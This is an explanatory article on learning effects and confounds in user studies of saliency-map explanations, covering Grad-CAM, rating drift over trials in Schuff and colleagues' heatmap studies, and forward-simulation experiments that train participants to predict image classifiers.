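# Learning effects and confounds in user studies of saliency-map explanations

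## Saliency maps, user studies and what participants learn during them

A saliency map shows how much each part of an input contributed to an AI model's output. For an image classifier, a program that sorts photographs into categories such as "lighthouse" or "tiger cat", the map is usually a heatmap laid over the photograph, often red where a region contributed most and blue where it contributed little. Saliency maps are among the most common tools of explainable AI, a field of research that aims to make the decisions of neural networks understandable to people. To test whether the maps do this, researchers run user studies. Participants work through a series of images, with or without maps, and the researchers record their answers, their response times and how much they say they trust the AI.

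By the thirtieth image in such a series, a participant has seen 29 predictions and perhaps 29 maps, and has used the same rating scale 29 times, all of which can affect the next answer. A learning effect is a change in a participant's answers caused by earlier trials. It makes the effect of the maps harder to measure, because practice and maps can both raise the same score. Learning effects may also help explain disagreements in the literature. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarizes that survey as finding that results on trust, usability, understanding and performance often conflict, mainly because researchers evaluate explanations in different ways.

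### What a saliency map shows

Grad-CAM is the most popular method for making saliency maps. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) found it in 57.4% of 68 user studies. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the method with a photograph of a dog and a cat. The map highlights the cat when it explains the category "tiger cat" and the dog when it explains "boxer".

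Grad-CAM works on convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through a stack of layers. Each filter in a layer produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter responds at each place in the image. Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer, where filters respond to things like object parts and the grid still preserves their position. For a category with score y, it first computes the gradient of y with respect to every cell of every feature map Aₖ, which measures how much y would change if the value in that cell rose slightly. It then averages the gradients over the Z cells of each map to get the map's weight, αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j). Finally, it multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets negative values to zero (ReLU), giving L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). L is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in the networks VGG and AlexNet, which software stretches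 to the size of the image and colours in.

The heatmap's soft edges come from stretching 196 cells over a whole photograph, so they carry no information about fine detail. The last step discards negative values, so a region that counted against "tiger cat" looks the same to a viewer as one that did not count at all.

A saliency map can mark a cat in an image without showing whether the network responded to its stripes, ears or outline. As Müller puts it, saliency maps convey where the AI attends, not what it does with the information there. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gives the example of a dog photograph for which the maps of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and for "transverse flute" look essentially the same. A person who saw only the husky map would probably find it convincing.

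A saliency map that shows only location can still be useful when the location itself is suspicious. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to tell doctors from nurses, and the maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. In the training images, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added images of female doctors and male nurses, test accuracy rose from 82% to 90%.

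All of this assumes that the map is faithful to the model. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) discusses a heatmap that highlights a cat's ears, from which almost anyone would conclude that the network recognises cats by their ears. The same paper describes a 2018 experiment in which many saliency methods gave nearly identical maps before and after researchers reset all of the model's learned parameters. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that does not depend on the model. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues note that current methods can disagree with one another and that users cannot check which map is right. Participants cannot learn anything about the model from a map that does not depend on it.

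### Judging the image and judging the AI

Müller sorts the tasks in user studies by whether they focus participants' attention on the image, the AI or both. In 39.7% of the studies, the focus was the image. For example, participants named a bird species or decided whether a scan contained a tumour, with the AI's suggestion and a saliency map to help them. The focus was the AI in 54.4% of the studies and both in the remaining 5.9%.

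The standard task for testing whether participants understand the AI is forward simulation, in which they predict its output for a new input. Participants often see the AI's answers in a training phase before a test phase in which the answers are hidden. Researchers reason that a person who can predict a model's output must understand something about how the model works. Other studies ask participants to spot a model that has learned the wrong thing. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier then labeled any picture with snow, or a light background, at the bottom as "wolf". Participants had to say whether they trusted it and how they thought it told the animals apart.

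Participants can do well at forward simulation without learning anything about the classifier if it is accurate and the images are easy. Suppose an AI classifies 90% of the photographs correctly and a participant recognises every object in them. The participant can name the true category each time and predict the AI's answer correctly 90% of the time. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out that people's high accuracy may simply coincide with the high accuracy of a well-trained network.

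One remedy is to ask participants both to predict the classifier's output and to classify each image themselves. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), 149 people did this for 60 images. The explanations were similar images from the dataset, not saliency maps, but the same method can be used with saliency maps. The revealing images are those where the classifier's output differs from the participant's own label, because participants can predict that output correctly only by setting their own view aside.

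### What researchers measure

Müller found that 77.9% of the studies measured accuracy, 14.7% timed participants, and 13.2% recorded how often participants agreed with the AI. Agreement needs the most careful interpretation of the three, because agreeing is good only when the AI is right. A participant who accepts every suggestion from an AI that is 80% accurate will have 100% agreement and 80% accuracy without looking at the images.

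Müller's review left out self-reports, but the survey by Rong and colleagues included them. It groups its measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of human and AI. Studies collect self-reports after each image, at the end of a block of images, or both. Ford and Keane (2022) did both in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, another study that explained classifications with similar examples. Their 96 participants used five-point scales to rate how correct each classification was and how helpful they found the explanation. After each block, they answered eight questions on trust and eight on satisfaction.

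A trust score from the end of a block depends on everything the participant saw in that block, including the AI's mistakes. In *Play MNIST For Me!*, Ford, Kenny and Keane (2020) ran two experiments with 349 people and found that people trusted a classifier less as its error rate rose above 4%. In the 2022 study, the researchers chose items to include many errors, so participants learned about a classifier that was wrong on 43% of the items, although the underlying model was about 96% accurate.

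Participants' ratings can also change when they have learned nothing useful. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of text, even highlighting random words raised people's trust in the machine's predictions. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a six-item questionnaire on how predictable a system feels and gave it to 200 users of a classifier that labels the sentiment of texts. Explanations changed how predictable the classifier felt to users, but not how often they predicted its output correctly.

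One item in that questionnaire is "I observed enough system responses to predict how the system behaves." Agreement with it ought to rise with the number of trials, whether or not participants see maps. If a researcher gives the questionnaire after a first block without maps and again after a second block with them, agreement should therefore rise somewhat even if the maps are useless.

### What there is to learn

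Participants can improve their map-reading skill, the ability to infer correctly from a saliency map what the model used. Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, divide the understanding of a heatmap into perception, comprehension and interpretation. A viewer has to pick out the coloured regions, know what the colours stand for, and connect the highlighted region to what the model did, which takes some knowledge of the model and its data. In their survey of 455 people, average accuracy was 51.4% and average confidence was 73%, so participants had a good deal left to learn and, on average, seem to have overestimated how well they understood the maps.

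Participants can also get better at the task itself. Somebody who sorts photographs of warblers for half an hour, and sees the right answer after each one, will know more about warblers at the end, even without saliency maps. How much people can learn this way depends on what they already know. In 69.1% of the studies in Müller's review, the images came from general collections that laypeople classify with ease, while 17.6% required fine distinctions, such as between similar birds. Ford and Keane included both situations in one study, where English-speaking participants judged classifications of familiar Arabic numerals and of numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Participants took longer with the Kannada numerals and had more trouble telling the classifier's errors from its correct answers. A second block of Kannada numerals could have taught them more about the numerals, which a second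 block of Arabic numerals could hardly have done.

Participants may also learn to anticipate the model. They may notice from its outputs alone that it confuses huskies with wolves or does badly on dark pictures. In the wolf study, Ribeiro and colleagues first showed 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine learning course, only ten predictions without explanations. Twelve of the students already mentioned snow or the background as something the classifier might be using.

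Finally, participants learn to use the response scale. Someone who rates the first map four out of five has nothing to compare it with. Ten maps later, the same person knows what a poor map looks like and might give the first one a two, even if their understanding of the model hasn't changed.

Most of these effects fit a distinction from Kenny, Ford and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining black-box classifiers using post-hoc explanations-by-example*. As Baer and colleagues cite it, users have separate mental models of the domain, the AI system and the explanation strategy, and a performance score can reflect any of them. Learning the task improves the mental model of the domain, watching the AI's outputs improves that of the AI, and practice with maps improves that of the explanation strategy. Familiarity with the response scale does not fit the distinction, because it changes how people report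 a judgement rather than what they know.

Baer and colleagues tried to eliminate the first of the three by replacing photographs with artificial time series, curves about which nobody could have prior knowledge. They told participants that an AI sorted the curves into two classes. A simulated heatmap marked the stretch of curve that decided the class, but not whether that stretch was a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), so participants had to use the heatmap to find the stretch and then look at the curve itself. Even so, a correct prediction could come from knowing the AI's rule or from knowing how to use the heatmap. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI relied on, 23 of the 200 participants described only the heatmap.

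### Who sees the maps, and when

In a between-participant design, each person sees only one condition. One group works with maps and another without, and both get the same amount of practice. Because the groups consist of different people, a study needs many participants for differences in skill and effort to average out. In a within-participant design, each person sees several conditions and serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people. But participants have already completed the first condition when they start the second. Müller found each pure design in 22.1% of the studies and a mixture of the two in 47.6%.

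In a within-participant design, practice can make saliency maps look more helpful than they are. Suppose participants name birds in one block without maps and get 60% right, then do a second block with maps and get 72% right. The maps appear to have added 12 points, but the participants had also practiced for a block by then. If practice alone adds 8 points, they would have reached 68% in the second block without maps, so the maps added only 4 points. Practice here is a confound, a factor that varies together with the condition being tested, so its effect can be mistaken for the condition's.

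If participants start with maps instead, the same effects produce scores of 64% with maps in the first block and 68% without them in the second, so the maps appear to do harm. Neither pair of scores alone shows the 8-point gain from practice. To measure it, a researcher needs to add a group that does both blocks without maps, or give half the participants the opposite order (counterbalancing). Counterbalancing works only if what people learn in each condition carries over equally to the other.

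The wolf study used this fixed order. After the ten predictions without explanations, Ribeiro and colleagues showed the same people the same ten images with explanations and repeated the questions. The number who trusted the bad classifier fell from 10 to 3 of 27, and the number who named snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. An explanation that marks the snow is a plausible cause of most of that rise. But participants were also seeing every image for the second time, and had just spent time thinking about how the classifier might work. The study had no group that looked twice without explanations, so we can't tell how many of the 13 extra people would have named snow or the background anyway.

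A study that is too short errs in the opposite direction. Suppose people need ten trials to learn to read a map, gain nothing from it during those trials, and gain 10 points on every trial afterwards. Their average gain would be 7.5 points over 40 trials, but just under 4 points over 16 trials, the length of the survey by Labarta and colleagues. A small study could easily miss a gain of 4 points. Such a delay is plausible. Among the participants whom Baer and colleagues gave fully correct heatmaps, with the AI's answer after every trial, average accuracy was not clearly above chance until the seventh trial. If the researchers had stopped after the sixth, they would have had no good evidence that these participants could predict the AI.

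## Rating studies that track how people read saliency maps from trial to trial

A study of learning has to look at answers in the order people gave them, because an average over a whole session hides any change during it. Some of the most detailed evidence of this kind comes from text rather than images. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) reports three studies of heatmaps over sentences, where each word has a coloured background and a deeper red means that the word contributed more to the AI's output. Participants saw one sentence at a time and rated how important a particular word had been to the AI, from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important).

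### Random colours and no training phase

For the main study, Schuff and colleagues hired 50 online crowdworkers. Each rated one word in each of 150 English sentences from customer reviews, which gave 7,500 ratings. The researchers presented the heatmaps as explanations of an AI that judges whether a review is positive or negative, but they had assigned the colours at random, partly to cover all shades evenly. They also argued that a heatmap should reflect the AI's reasoning even where that reasoning makes no sense to people, and that odd-looking heatmaps were therefore a fair test.

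Each participant saw their own random colours and sentence order. Deeper reds and stronger words were therefore no more likely to appear late in the session than early, so a steady change in the ratings has to come from the participants themselves. Participants also had no AI to learn about, because the colours followed no rule.

Schuff and colleagues left out a training phase because they wanted to record how participants got used to the heatmaps. They also saw a practical use for this data, since if people's readings settle only after many heatmaps, someone who checks an AI by looking at its explanations should look at enough of them. The researchers hid three trap sentences in the last two thirds of the session to catch inattentive participants. They replaced one person who failed all three. Everyone else passed every trap, so inattention is unlikely to explain the changes in the ratings.

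### How the statistical model works

The researchers analysed the ratings with an ordinal generalized additive mixed model. An ordinal model treats ratings as ordered categories, so the step from 1 to 2 need not be as large as the step from 6 to 7. In this model, a participant forms an impression of a word's importance on a hidden continuous scale, and six cut points divide the scale into the seven ratings. In the English study, the cut points were −1, 1.31, 3.29, 5.15, 7.1 and 9.22. An impression of 4 therefore becomes a rating of 4, an impression of 6 becomes a 5, and anything above 9.22 becomes a 7.

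"Additive" means that the impression is a sum of separate contributions:

impression = f₁(colour) + f₂(trial position) + f₃(word length) + … + participant + sentence + chance

Each f is a smooth curve that the software estimates from the ratings. The software penalises bends, so a curve stays flat or straight unless the ratings clearly support a more complicated shape. The effective degrees of freedom measure how complicated each curve is. A value near 0 means the curve is flat, a value near 1 means it is roughly a straight line, and higher values mean it bends. The model also has interaction terms for pairs of factors, which can show whether the effect of colour changes during the session.

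The participant and sentence terms are random effects, which make the model "mixed". Some people give higher ratings throughout, and some react more strongly to colour than others. Without random effects, the analysis would treat 150 ratings from one generous rater as 150 independent pieces of evidence.

The trial-position curve, f₂, describes how the impression changes over the session when everything else stays the same. Suppose one person sees the same shade of red on similar words in sentences 10 and 140. If the curve is one unit higher at sentence 140, so is the expected impression. In the middle of the scale, where the cut points are about two units apart, that is about half a rating point. The curve doesn't show which of the two ratings is better.

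### Ratings rose over the session

In the English study, ratings rose almost in a straight line throughout the session (effective degrees of freedom 1.09, p = 0.0001), with no sign of levelling off by sentence 150. The rise was small compared with the effect of colour, which had by far the largest influence on the ratings, as one would hope.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, German sentences and a supposed fact-checking AI. Ratings rose again but levelled off after about half of the 150 sentences. The researchers suggest that participants got used to the range of colours sooner because the German sentences were longer and so had more coloured words per trial. If so, the English ratings would also have levelled off in a longer session. But the two studies also differed in language, task and participants, so sentence length is only one possible explanation.

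Trial position was one of several factors that affected ratings but should not have. In both studies, ratings also depended on word length and sentence length. English-speaking participants gave higher ratings to emotionally strong words, although the colours were unrelated to the words' meaning. One of them gave a red full stop only a 3, explaining that they were uncertain why a full stop would be important.

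### Calibration or better map reading?

Schuff and colleagues think that participants started with cautious ratings to leave room for more extreme sentences, and then calibrated their use of the scale. Some comments support this. One participant who gave a word a 7 wrote, "Now I understand the range of red colors better." Others said they had compared a word's shade with those around it. People who rate by comparison need to see some dark reds before they know which shades deserve a 7.

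Outside AI, Unkelbach and Memmert (2014) argue in *Serial Position Effects in Evaluative Judgments* that people who judge a series of performances avoid extreme categories until they have calibrated their standards. Early on, they therefore mark good performers too low and bad ones too high. If the same holds for heatmaps, ratings should spread out over the session, rising for dark words and falling for pale ones. Testing for an interaction between colour and trial position should detect this.

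The evidence for such a spread is mixed. In the English study, the interaction was significant (p = 0.0001), so the drift depended on colour, but significance alone doesn't establish that ratings spread in the predicted way. In the German study, the interaction was not significant (p = 0.58). Ratings there seem to have risen by similar amounts for pale and dark words, which looks more like a general upward drift than calibration in Unkelbach and Memmert's sense. But the German study had only 25 participants, so it could have missed a modest interaction.

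Ratings also drift upward in settings without saliency maps. *Save the Last Dance for Me* (2005) found that ratings in the Eurovision Song Contest increased with a performer's place in the running order, whether judges gave their marks after each performance or at the end. Marks in figure skating championships rose in the same roughly linear way. The drift in the English study may therefore have little to do with saliency maps. A control group that rated something other than heatmaps 150 times would have helped show whether it does.

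The study can't show whether participants instead became better at reading the heatmaps, because it defines no correct rating. A rise from 4 to 5 for the same shade therefore can't be counted as an improvement or a decline. Even if ratings followed colour more closely towards the end, participants might have been reading the colours better, or reading them exactly as before but using more of the scale.

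If participants were learning to attend to colour alone, irrelevant factors should have lost their influence. This is a fairer test of learning, and the results did not clearly show such a decline. The tendency to rate very long words lower grew until about the 55th English sentence, then weakened. The influence of emotional words did not change significantly over the session (p = 0.17), nor did the influence of word length or sentence length in the German study. These are weak tests, because a study can easily miss a gradual change in an already small effect. Still, the well-established drift in the ratings has not been shown to reflect a gain in map-reading skill.

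Whatever its cause, the drift, like practice, confounds any study where participants rate all the maps from one saliency method before those from another.

### Did colour correction remove the learning effect?

Schuff and colleagues then tried to counteract these distortions. Each of 60 new participants rated 50 sentences with ordinary heatmaps, 50 with colour-corrected heatmaps and 50 with bar charts that had one bar per word. This time the saliency scores came from applying integrated gradients, a widely used saliency method, to a real classifier.

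The colour correction uses the statistical model from the English study to predict how important a word will seem. It predicts this once for the word in its actual context (p), including its length, sentence and trial position, and once for the same saliency score in a fixed reference context (p_ref). The predicted bias is b = p − p_ref. If b is positive, the word will seem too important, so the software makes it slightly paler, and if b is negative, the software deepens the red. The software adjusts each word in turn and repeats the process in smaller and smaller steps, because changing one word's colour also changes how the others look by comparison.

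The reference context has a trial position of about 130, late in the session. The correction therefore tends to deepen the colours early on, when the statistical model predicts cautious ratings. Even a perfect correction would remove the learning effect only from the ratings, because participants would still be cautious at first and the stronger reds would offset their caution. The correction could also interfere with learning, since the same score would have a different shade at sentence 5 than at sentence 145.

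The paper concludes that the correction removed the learning effect, but the ordinary heatmaps showed no clear learning effect to remove. The paper's main evidence is that the trial-position curve for the corrected heatmaps was almost perfectly flat (effective degrees of freedom 0.0009, p = 0.64). The curve for the ordinary heatmaps in the same study was not significant either (p = 0.26), and the paper's own summary of its findings lists no effect of trial position for them. Only the bar charts showed a significant change (p = 0.025), with ratings that started high and fell.

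To show that the correction helped, the researchers would need to compare the curves for the corrected and ordinary heatmaps directly and find a difference. For trial position, the only direct comparison they report in the text is between the bar charts and the ordinary heatmaps, and they found no significant difference. An appendix plots the corrected heatmaps against the ordinary ones, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that plot in the text.

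Two features of the design make the result harder to interpret. Schuff and colleagues showed the sentences in a fixed order, so that any order effects would be the same for all three displays. But when the same sentence always comes 20th, the analysis can't cleanly separate the effect of that sentence from the effect of its position. The earlier studies avoided this problem by randomizing the order. Each display also received only 3,000 ratings, which makes a small drift harder to detect.

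Every participant also used all three displays. The researchers balanced the order of the displays across participants, but order was still significantly related to ratings of the ordinary heatmaps (p = 0.004) and the corrected ones (p < 0.0001), though not of the bar charts (p = 0.56). Carryover is a plausible explanation, because a person who has just seen 50 heatmaps with strengthened colours may find ordinary reds pale. However, three displays allow six orders, with only about ten people for each, so some of the difference could come from who happened to be in which group.

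The bar charts seem to have been more successful, though against a different distortion, the effect of word length. Word length significantly affected ratings of the ordinary heatmaps in this study (p < 0.0001), but its curve was flat for bar charts. This is probably because longer words have a larger coloured area in a heatmap, whereas all bars have the same width. Bars also have a visible top and bottom, so participants can tell how high a score is without having seen others, although they still judged words relative to their neighbours.

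The colour correction may have created new distortions. Sentence length, emotional strength and capitalisation had significant effects on ratings of the corrected heatmaps but not of the ordinary ones. One possible cause is that the correction relied on biases from the first study, which used different participants and random scores, so it would overcorrect wherever those biases were weaker in the new study.

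### Later studies of how people perceive saliency maps

*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023), a follow-up study of text, found the effect of trial position again. In the study, 100 people answered the same question about words in 150 Wikipedia sentences. The paper describes no training phase, and its statistical model included trial position. The effect was significant for the 64 people who saw random colours. It was also significant for the 36 who saw scores from SHAP, another common saliency method, applied to a real AI, so drift is not limited to meaningless heatmaps.

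The paper does not report whether ratings rose or fell, and it leaves the calibration question open. The researchers dropped the interactions between the original factors because including them made the model unstable, so the analysis can't show whether the drift differed between pale and dark words. The paper's main finding is that the colours of neighbouring words affected a word's rating. With random colours, a deep red on "New" could raise the rating of "York", while a deep red on an unrelated neighbour tended to lower a word's rating. Because participants judged colours against their surroundings within a sentence, it is more plausible that they also judged them against earlier sentences.

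For images, the best evidence of an order effect comes from pilot experiments for *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Li and Berger, 2023), which asked participants whether a Grad-CAM map captured the object in a photograph. When participants saw one map at a time, their answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the maps. The researchers therefore switched to a three-by-three grid of versions of the same map, which let participants compare versions from the start, and asked them to pick all the versions that captured the object well.

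In the main study, 90 people completed 60 such grids each. One third saw heatmaps, one third saw contour lines and one third saw plain masks that either showed or hid each part of the image. Zhao and colleagues gave participants instructions and required them to pass a qualification test of four easy trials. On average, people accepted 3.6 of the nine versions when maps covered too much and 2.4 when they covered too little. The grid may have solved the problem from the pilot, but participants could still have grown stricter or more lenient over the 60 trials. The analysis could not detect this because neither of the paper's two statistical models has a term for trial position.

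Labarta and colleagues surveyed 455 people to study the effect of heatmap colour. Each participant judged whether an AI had classified each of 16 images correctly, using heatmaps in three colour scales. One of the scales, Cividis, was designed for people with colour vision deficiency. Colour scale did not significantly affect accuracy. The 78 participants with visual impairments reported less confidence and more effort than the others, and Cividis did not narrow these gaps. The paper reports neither a training phase nor an analysis of trial position, and participants saw only about five images per scale, so they had little time to get used to each one.

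The average accuracy of 51.4% limits how much these participants can have learned. If they were at chance (50%) over the first eight images, they must have averaged 52.8% over the last eight. They seem to have learned almost nothing about telling the AI's errors from its correct answers over sixteen images, with no training and three colour scales to get used to.

Studies from 2026 often train participants, randomise the order of the maps, or both. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) gave people a detailed tutorial and then 20 heatmaps in random order, five from each of four methods. *SketchXplain* (2026), which compared ways of explaining how an AI reads facial expressions, used a tutorial and screening questions before its 72 trials. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience each rated 60 maps for sufficiency and trust, also in random order.

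Randomising protects against drift by spreading it evenly over the methods on average, but it doesn't measure the drift or stop it from adding noise to the ratings. A tutorial can explain the colours, but a change that was still going on after 150 sentences is unlikely to finish during the tutorial.

In some studies, participants also learn from feedback during the task. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) showed 200 people 31 heatmaps each and asked them to choose the kind of object the AI was focusing on. After each answer, it revealed the correct one and asked how well the heatmap worked. Participants could therefore learn what a heatmap for a given kind of object looks like, which alone could raise their accuracy. They also rated each heatmap after learning what it was supposed to show, which can make even a vague one look convincing.

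## Experiments that train participants and then ask them to predict the AI

Ratings have no right answer, so a change in participants' ratings doesn't show that they learned anything. Forward simulation avoids this problem because researchers can check each prediction against the AI's actual output. If participants who trained with saliency maps then predict the AI's output better than those who trained without them, they probably learned something about the AI from the maps.

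### How the design works

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran such an experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. As in the wolf study by Ribeiro and colleagues, the classifier relied on the background, such as snow or grass. The experiment had four steps:

1. After a practice session and a quiz, each participant joined one of eight groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw maps, each from a different saliency method. One group saw no maps, and a control group saw maps that mark eye-catching parts of a photograph and have nothing to do with the classifier.
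2. Participants studied five photographs with the classifier's answers and, except in the no-map group, a map for each.
3. They then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new photographs, which came without answers or maps. The five examples stayed available on the screen, so nobody had to memorise them.
4. They repeated steps 2 and 3 twice with new photographs.

A prediction counted as correct if it matched the classifier's answer, even when that answer was wrong. The classifier misclassified half the photographs, so a person who always named the right animal would score 50%.

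The test has to hide the AI's answer because participants could otherwise copy it. Hiding it matters just as much when participants predict whether the AI will be right. Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) note in *It Takes Two to Tango* that a participant who saw the answer would only have to compare it with the image.

A map shown during the test can also reveal the AI's answer. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, imagine a bird detector whose maps always highlight the upper half of the image when it finds a bird and the lower half when it doesn't. Anyone who noticed this could predict the detector's answers perfectly without knowing how it recognises birds. Colin and colleagues report that they showed only the image during the test for this reason, although Baer and colleagues describe the participants as predicting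 from the maps. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020), which uses computer models as the students, and *ConSim* (2025), which studies concepts rather than heatmaps, also provide explanations only during training.

Two studies kept the explanations at test and dealt with leaks in other ways. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), which studied explanations written in words, checked whether a language model could guess the answer from the explanation alone. The model could do so for about 85% of the human-written explanations in one dataset and 97% in another. The study then measured the benefit of explanations separately for leaking and non-leaking cases and averaged the two. Baer and colleagues, who used heatmaps, placed the decisive stretch of each curve at random, regardless of the curve's class, so the position of the colour did not reveal the class.

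### Learning from the AI's answers alone

People can learn a lot about an AI without seeing a saliency map. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a visual question answering model, which answers questions about photographs. Each participant got one question, such as "What time is it?", and 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. They had to pick the model's exact answer from the 1,000 it could give. Participants who saw the model's answer after each training photograph correctly predicted 51.11% of its answers in the test, compared with 21.27% for those who worked through the same number of photographs without this feedback. Since both groups had equal practice with the task and the answer menu, the 30-point difference must come from the feedback.

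People could make part of that gain with little understanding of the model. Someone who always gave the model's most common answer to the question would have scored 31.43%. Feedback also taught people that the model answers "What time is it?" with words like "daytime" rather than a clock time. But to get from 31% to 51%, they had to learn how the model's answer varied with the photograph. Some realised, for example, that the model counts people badly and relies on the general layout of the scene.

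They also learned fast. The 2017 paper reports that their average accuracy during training was 49.3%, nearly as high as in the test. If people start at 21% and end at 51%, they can average 49.3% over 50 photographs only if they stay at the untrained level for about three of them. The real number of photographs may be somewhat higher, because participants could scroll back through earlier feedback during training, which probably helped them.

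But good performance in training does not guarantee learning, and comparing teaching methods by training accuracy alone can favor the worse one. In another version of the experiment, Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained people on montages of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer. This made the answer easier to guess, and training accuracy rose to 68.7%. When tested on single photographs, however, these people predicted only 41.6% of the answers correctly, about ten points less than people who had trained on single photographs.

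Chandrasekaran and colleagues then added maps to the feedback, using either Grad-CAM or the model's own attention maps, which show the regions it weighted most. Neither significantly improved predictions. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there. However, the groups were small enough that the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. In the 2017 version, each group had only 14 people, two for each of the seven questions. The researchers needed new people for every setting because familiarity with the model would have carried over from one setting to the next.

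Saliency maps also gave no added benefit in a later study of an object detector, a model that draws boxes around the things it finds in an image. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Saliency-Based Explainable AI Methods Help Us Understand AI's Decisions?*, asked 68 people to predict a detector's behaviour in driving scenes before and after a training phase with 32 images. During training, everyone saw coloured boxes around the detector's hits, misses and false alarms, and half could also switch to saliency maps.

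After training, participants found more of the detector's false alarms (p < .001) and were better at judging whether covering part of a vehicle would change the output (p = .009). They did not get better at telling which vehicles the detector would miss. The people with saliency maps did not improve significantly more than the others on any of these measures.

The gain on false alarms may be smaller than it looks. Qi and colleagues scored the share of false alarms that participants found, with no penalty for wrong guesses. Participants guessed more false alarms after training, and clicking on more objects would raise the score by itself. They probably learned that the detector often reports things that aren't there, and perhaps less about where it does so. This fits their estimates of the detector's overall performance, which after training were less like their own performance at spotting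 vehicles but no closer to the detector's. The study also had no group that took both tests without training in between, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Eye tracking showed that participants looked at much the same places with and without the maps, which may explain why the maps were redundant. A heatmap of participants' gaze identified the regions that mattered to the detector about as well as the saliency maps did. A map that marks a car tells people little if they were already looking at that car. For vehicles the detector missed, the maps usually showed nothing, because these methods only highlight objects that the detector found.

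### When maps speed up learning

Colin and colleagues measured the benefit of maps as a ratio:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) / P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x))

Here, f(x) is the classifier's answer for image x, and ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) is the prediction of a participant who has studied K examples with maps. ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) is the prediction of a participant who has studied the same examples without maps, so the 0 does not mean zero examples. A Utility-K of 1 means the maps made no difference, and 1.2 means 20% more correct predictions with maps. The overall score, Utility, is defined as the area under the curve of Utility-K for 5, 10 and 15 examples, but the published scores match the average of the three Utility-K values. For Grad-CAM on wolves and huskies, these values are 77.6/55.7, 85.7/66.2 and 84.1/62.9, which average 1.34.

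Dividing by the no-map group's accuracy removes the effect of what people learn from practice and from the classifier's answers. Colin and colleagues contrast this with Hase and Bansal's earlier study of tabular data, in which participants always saw the same items first without explanations and then with them.

The researchers ran the experiment on three datasets. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions after 5, 10 and 15 examples for five of the eight groups. A plain gradient map colours each pixel by how strongly a tiny change to that pixel would affect the classifier's score. SmoothGrad averages such maps over many noisy copies of the image.

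| Group | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No maps | 55.7, 66.2, 62.9 | 70.1, 76.8, 78.6 | 58.8, 62.2, 58.8 |
| Unrelated maps | 53.3, 61.0, 61.4 | 72.0, 78.0, 80.2 | 60.7, 59.2, 48.5 |
| Grad-CAM | 77.6, 85.7, 84.1 | 81.9, 83.5, 82.4 | 54.4, 52.5, 54.1 |
| SmoothGrad | 68.7, 75.3, 78.0 | 83.0, 85.7, 86.3 | 50.3, 55.0, 61.4 |
| Plain gradient | 53.9, 69.6, 73.3 | 83.2, 88.7, 82.4 | 61.7, 60.2, 58.2 |

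With wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM helped quickly. Participants who had seen five Grad-CAM maps were 22 points ahead of the no-map group, and ten more maps did not widen the gap. Plain gradient maps seem to have taken longer to help. Participants who used them were 2 points behind the no-map group after five examples and 10 points ahead after fifteen, so a study that ended after the first session would have shown no benefit. Colin and colleagues suggest that these maps look noisy when a classifier relies on something as large as the background. However, each percentage is based on only about 210 predictions, so chance could explain much of the improvement with gradient maps. Over all three sessions, participants did significantly better with Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad or Occlusion maps than with no maps.

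In the second experiment, people learned how a classifier distinguishes leaves from two plant families that differ in details such as veins and margins rather than in overall shape. All six saliency methods beat the no-map group in every session, and three did so significantly overall. But their average lead shrank from 10.9 points after five examples to 8.1 after ten and 4.5 after fifteen, mainly because the no-map group was catching up. The maps may have sped up learning without increasing how much people eventually learned. If so, a longer experiment would have found a smaller benefit. This trend depends heavily on one no-map group of about 30 people, so it needs to be replicated.

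No method helped participants predict the classifier's output on photographs of kit foxes and red foxes. Colin and colleagues attribute this to a familiar limitation of saliency maps, which show which parts of an image influence a classifier but not which features it uses there. In support, they found that the maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Fel's thesis *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the same line of work, also concludes that maps are enough to find biases in simple settings but not in complex ones.

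Another possible explanation is that the classifier's errors on this pair of species follow no rule that a layperson could pick up from 15 examples with any kind of help. The researchers had chosen the pair because the classifier often confuses the two species. The no-map group scored 58.8% after both the first and last sessions, so people learned nothing measurable from the classifier's answers either.

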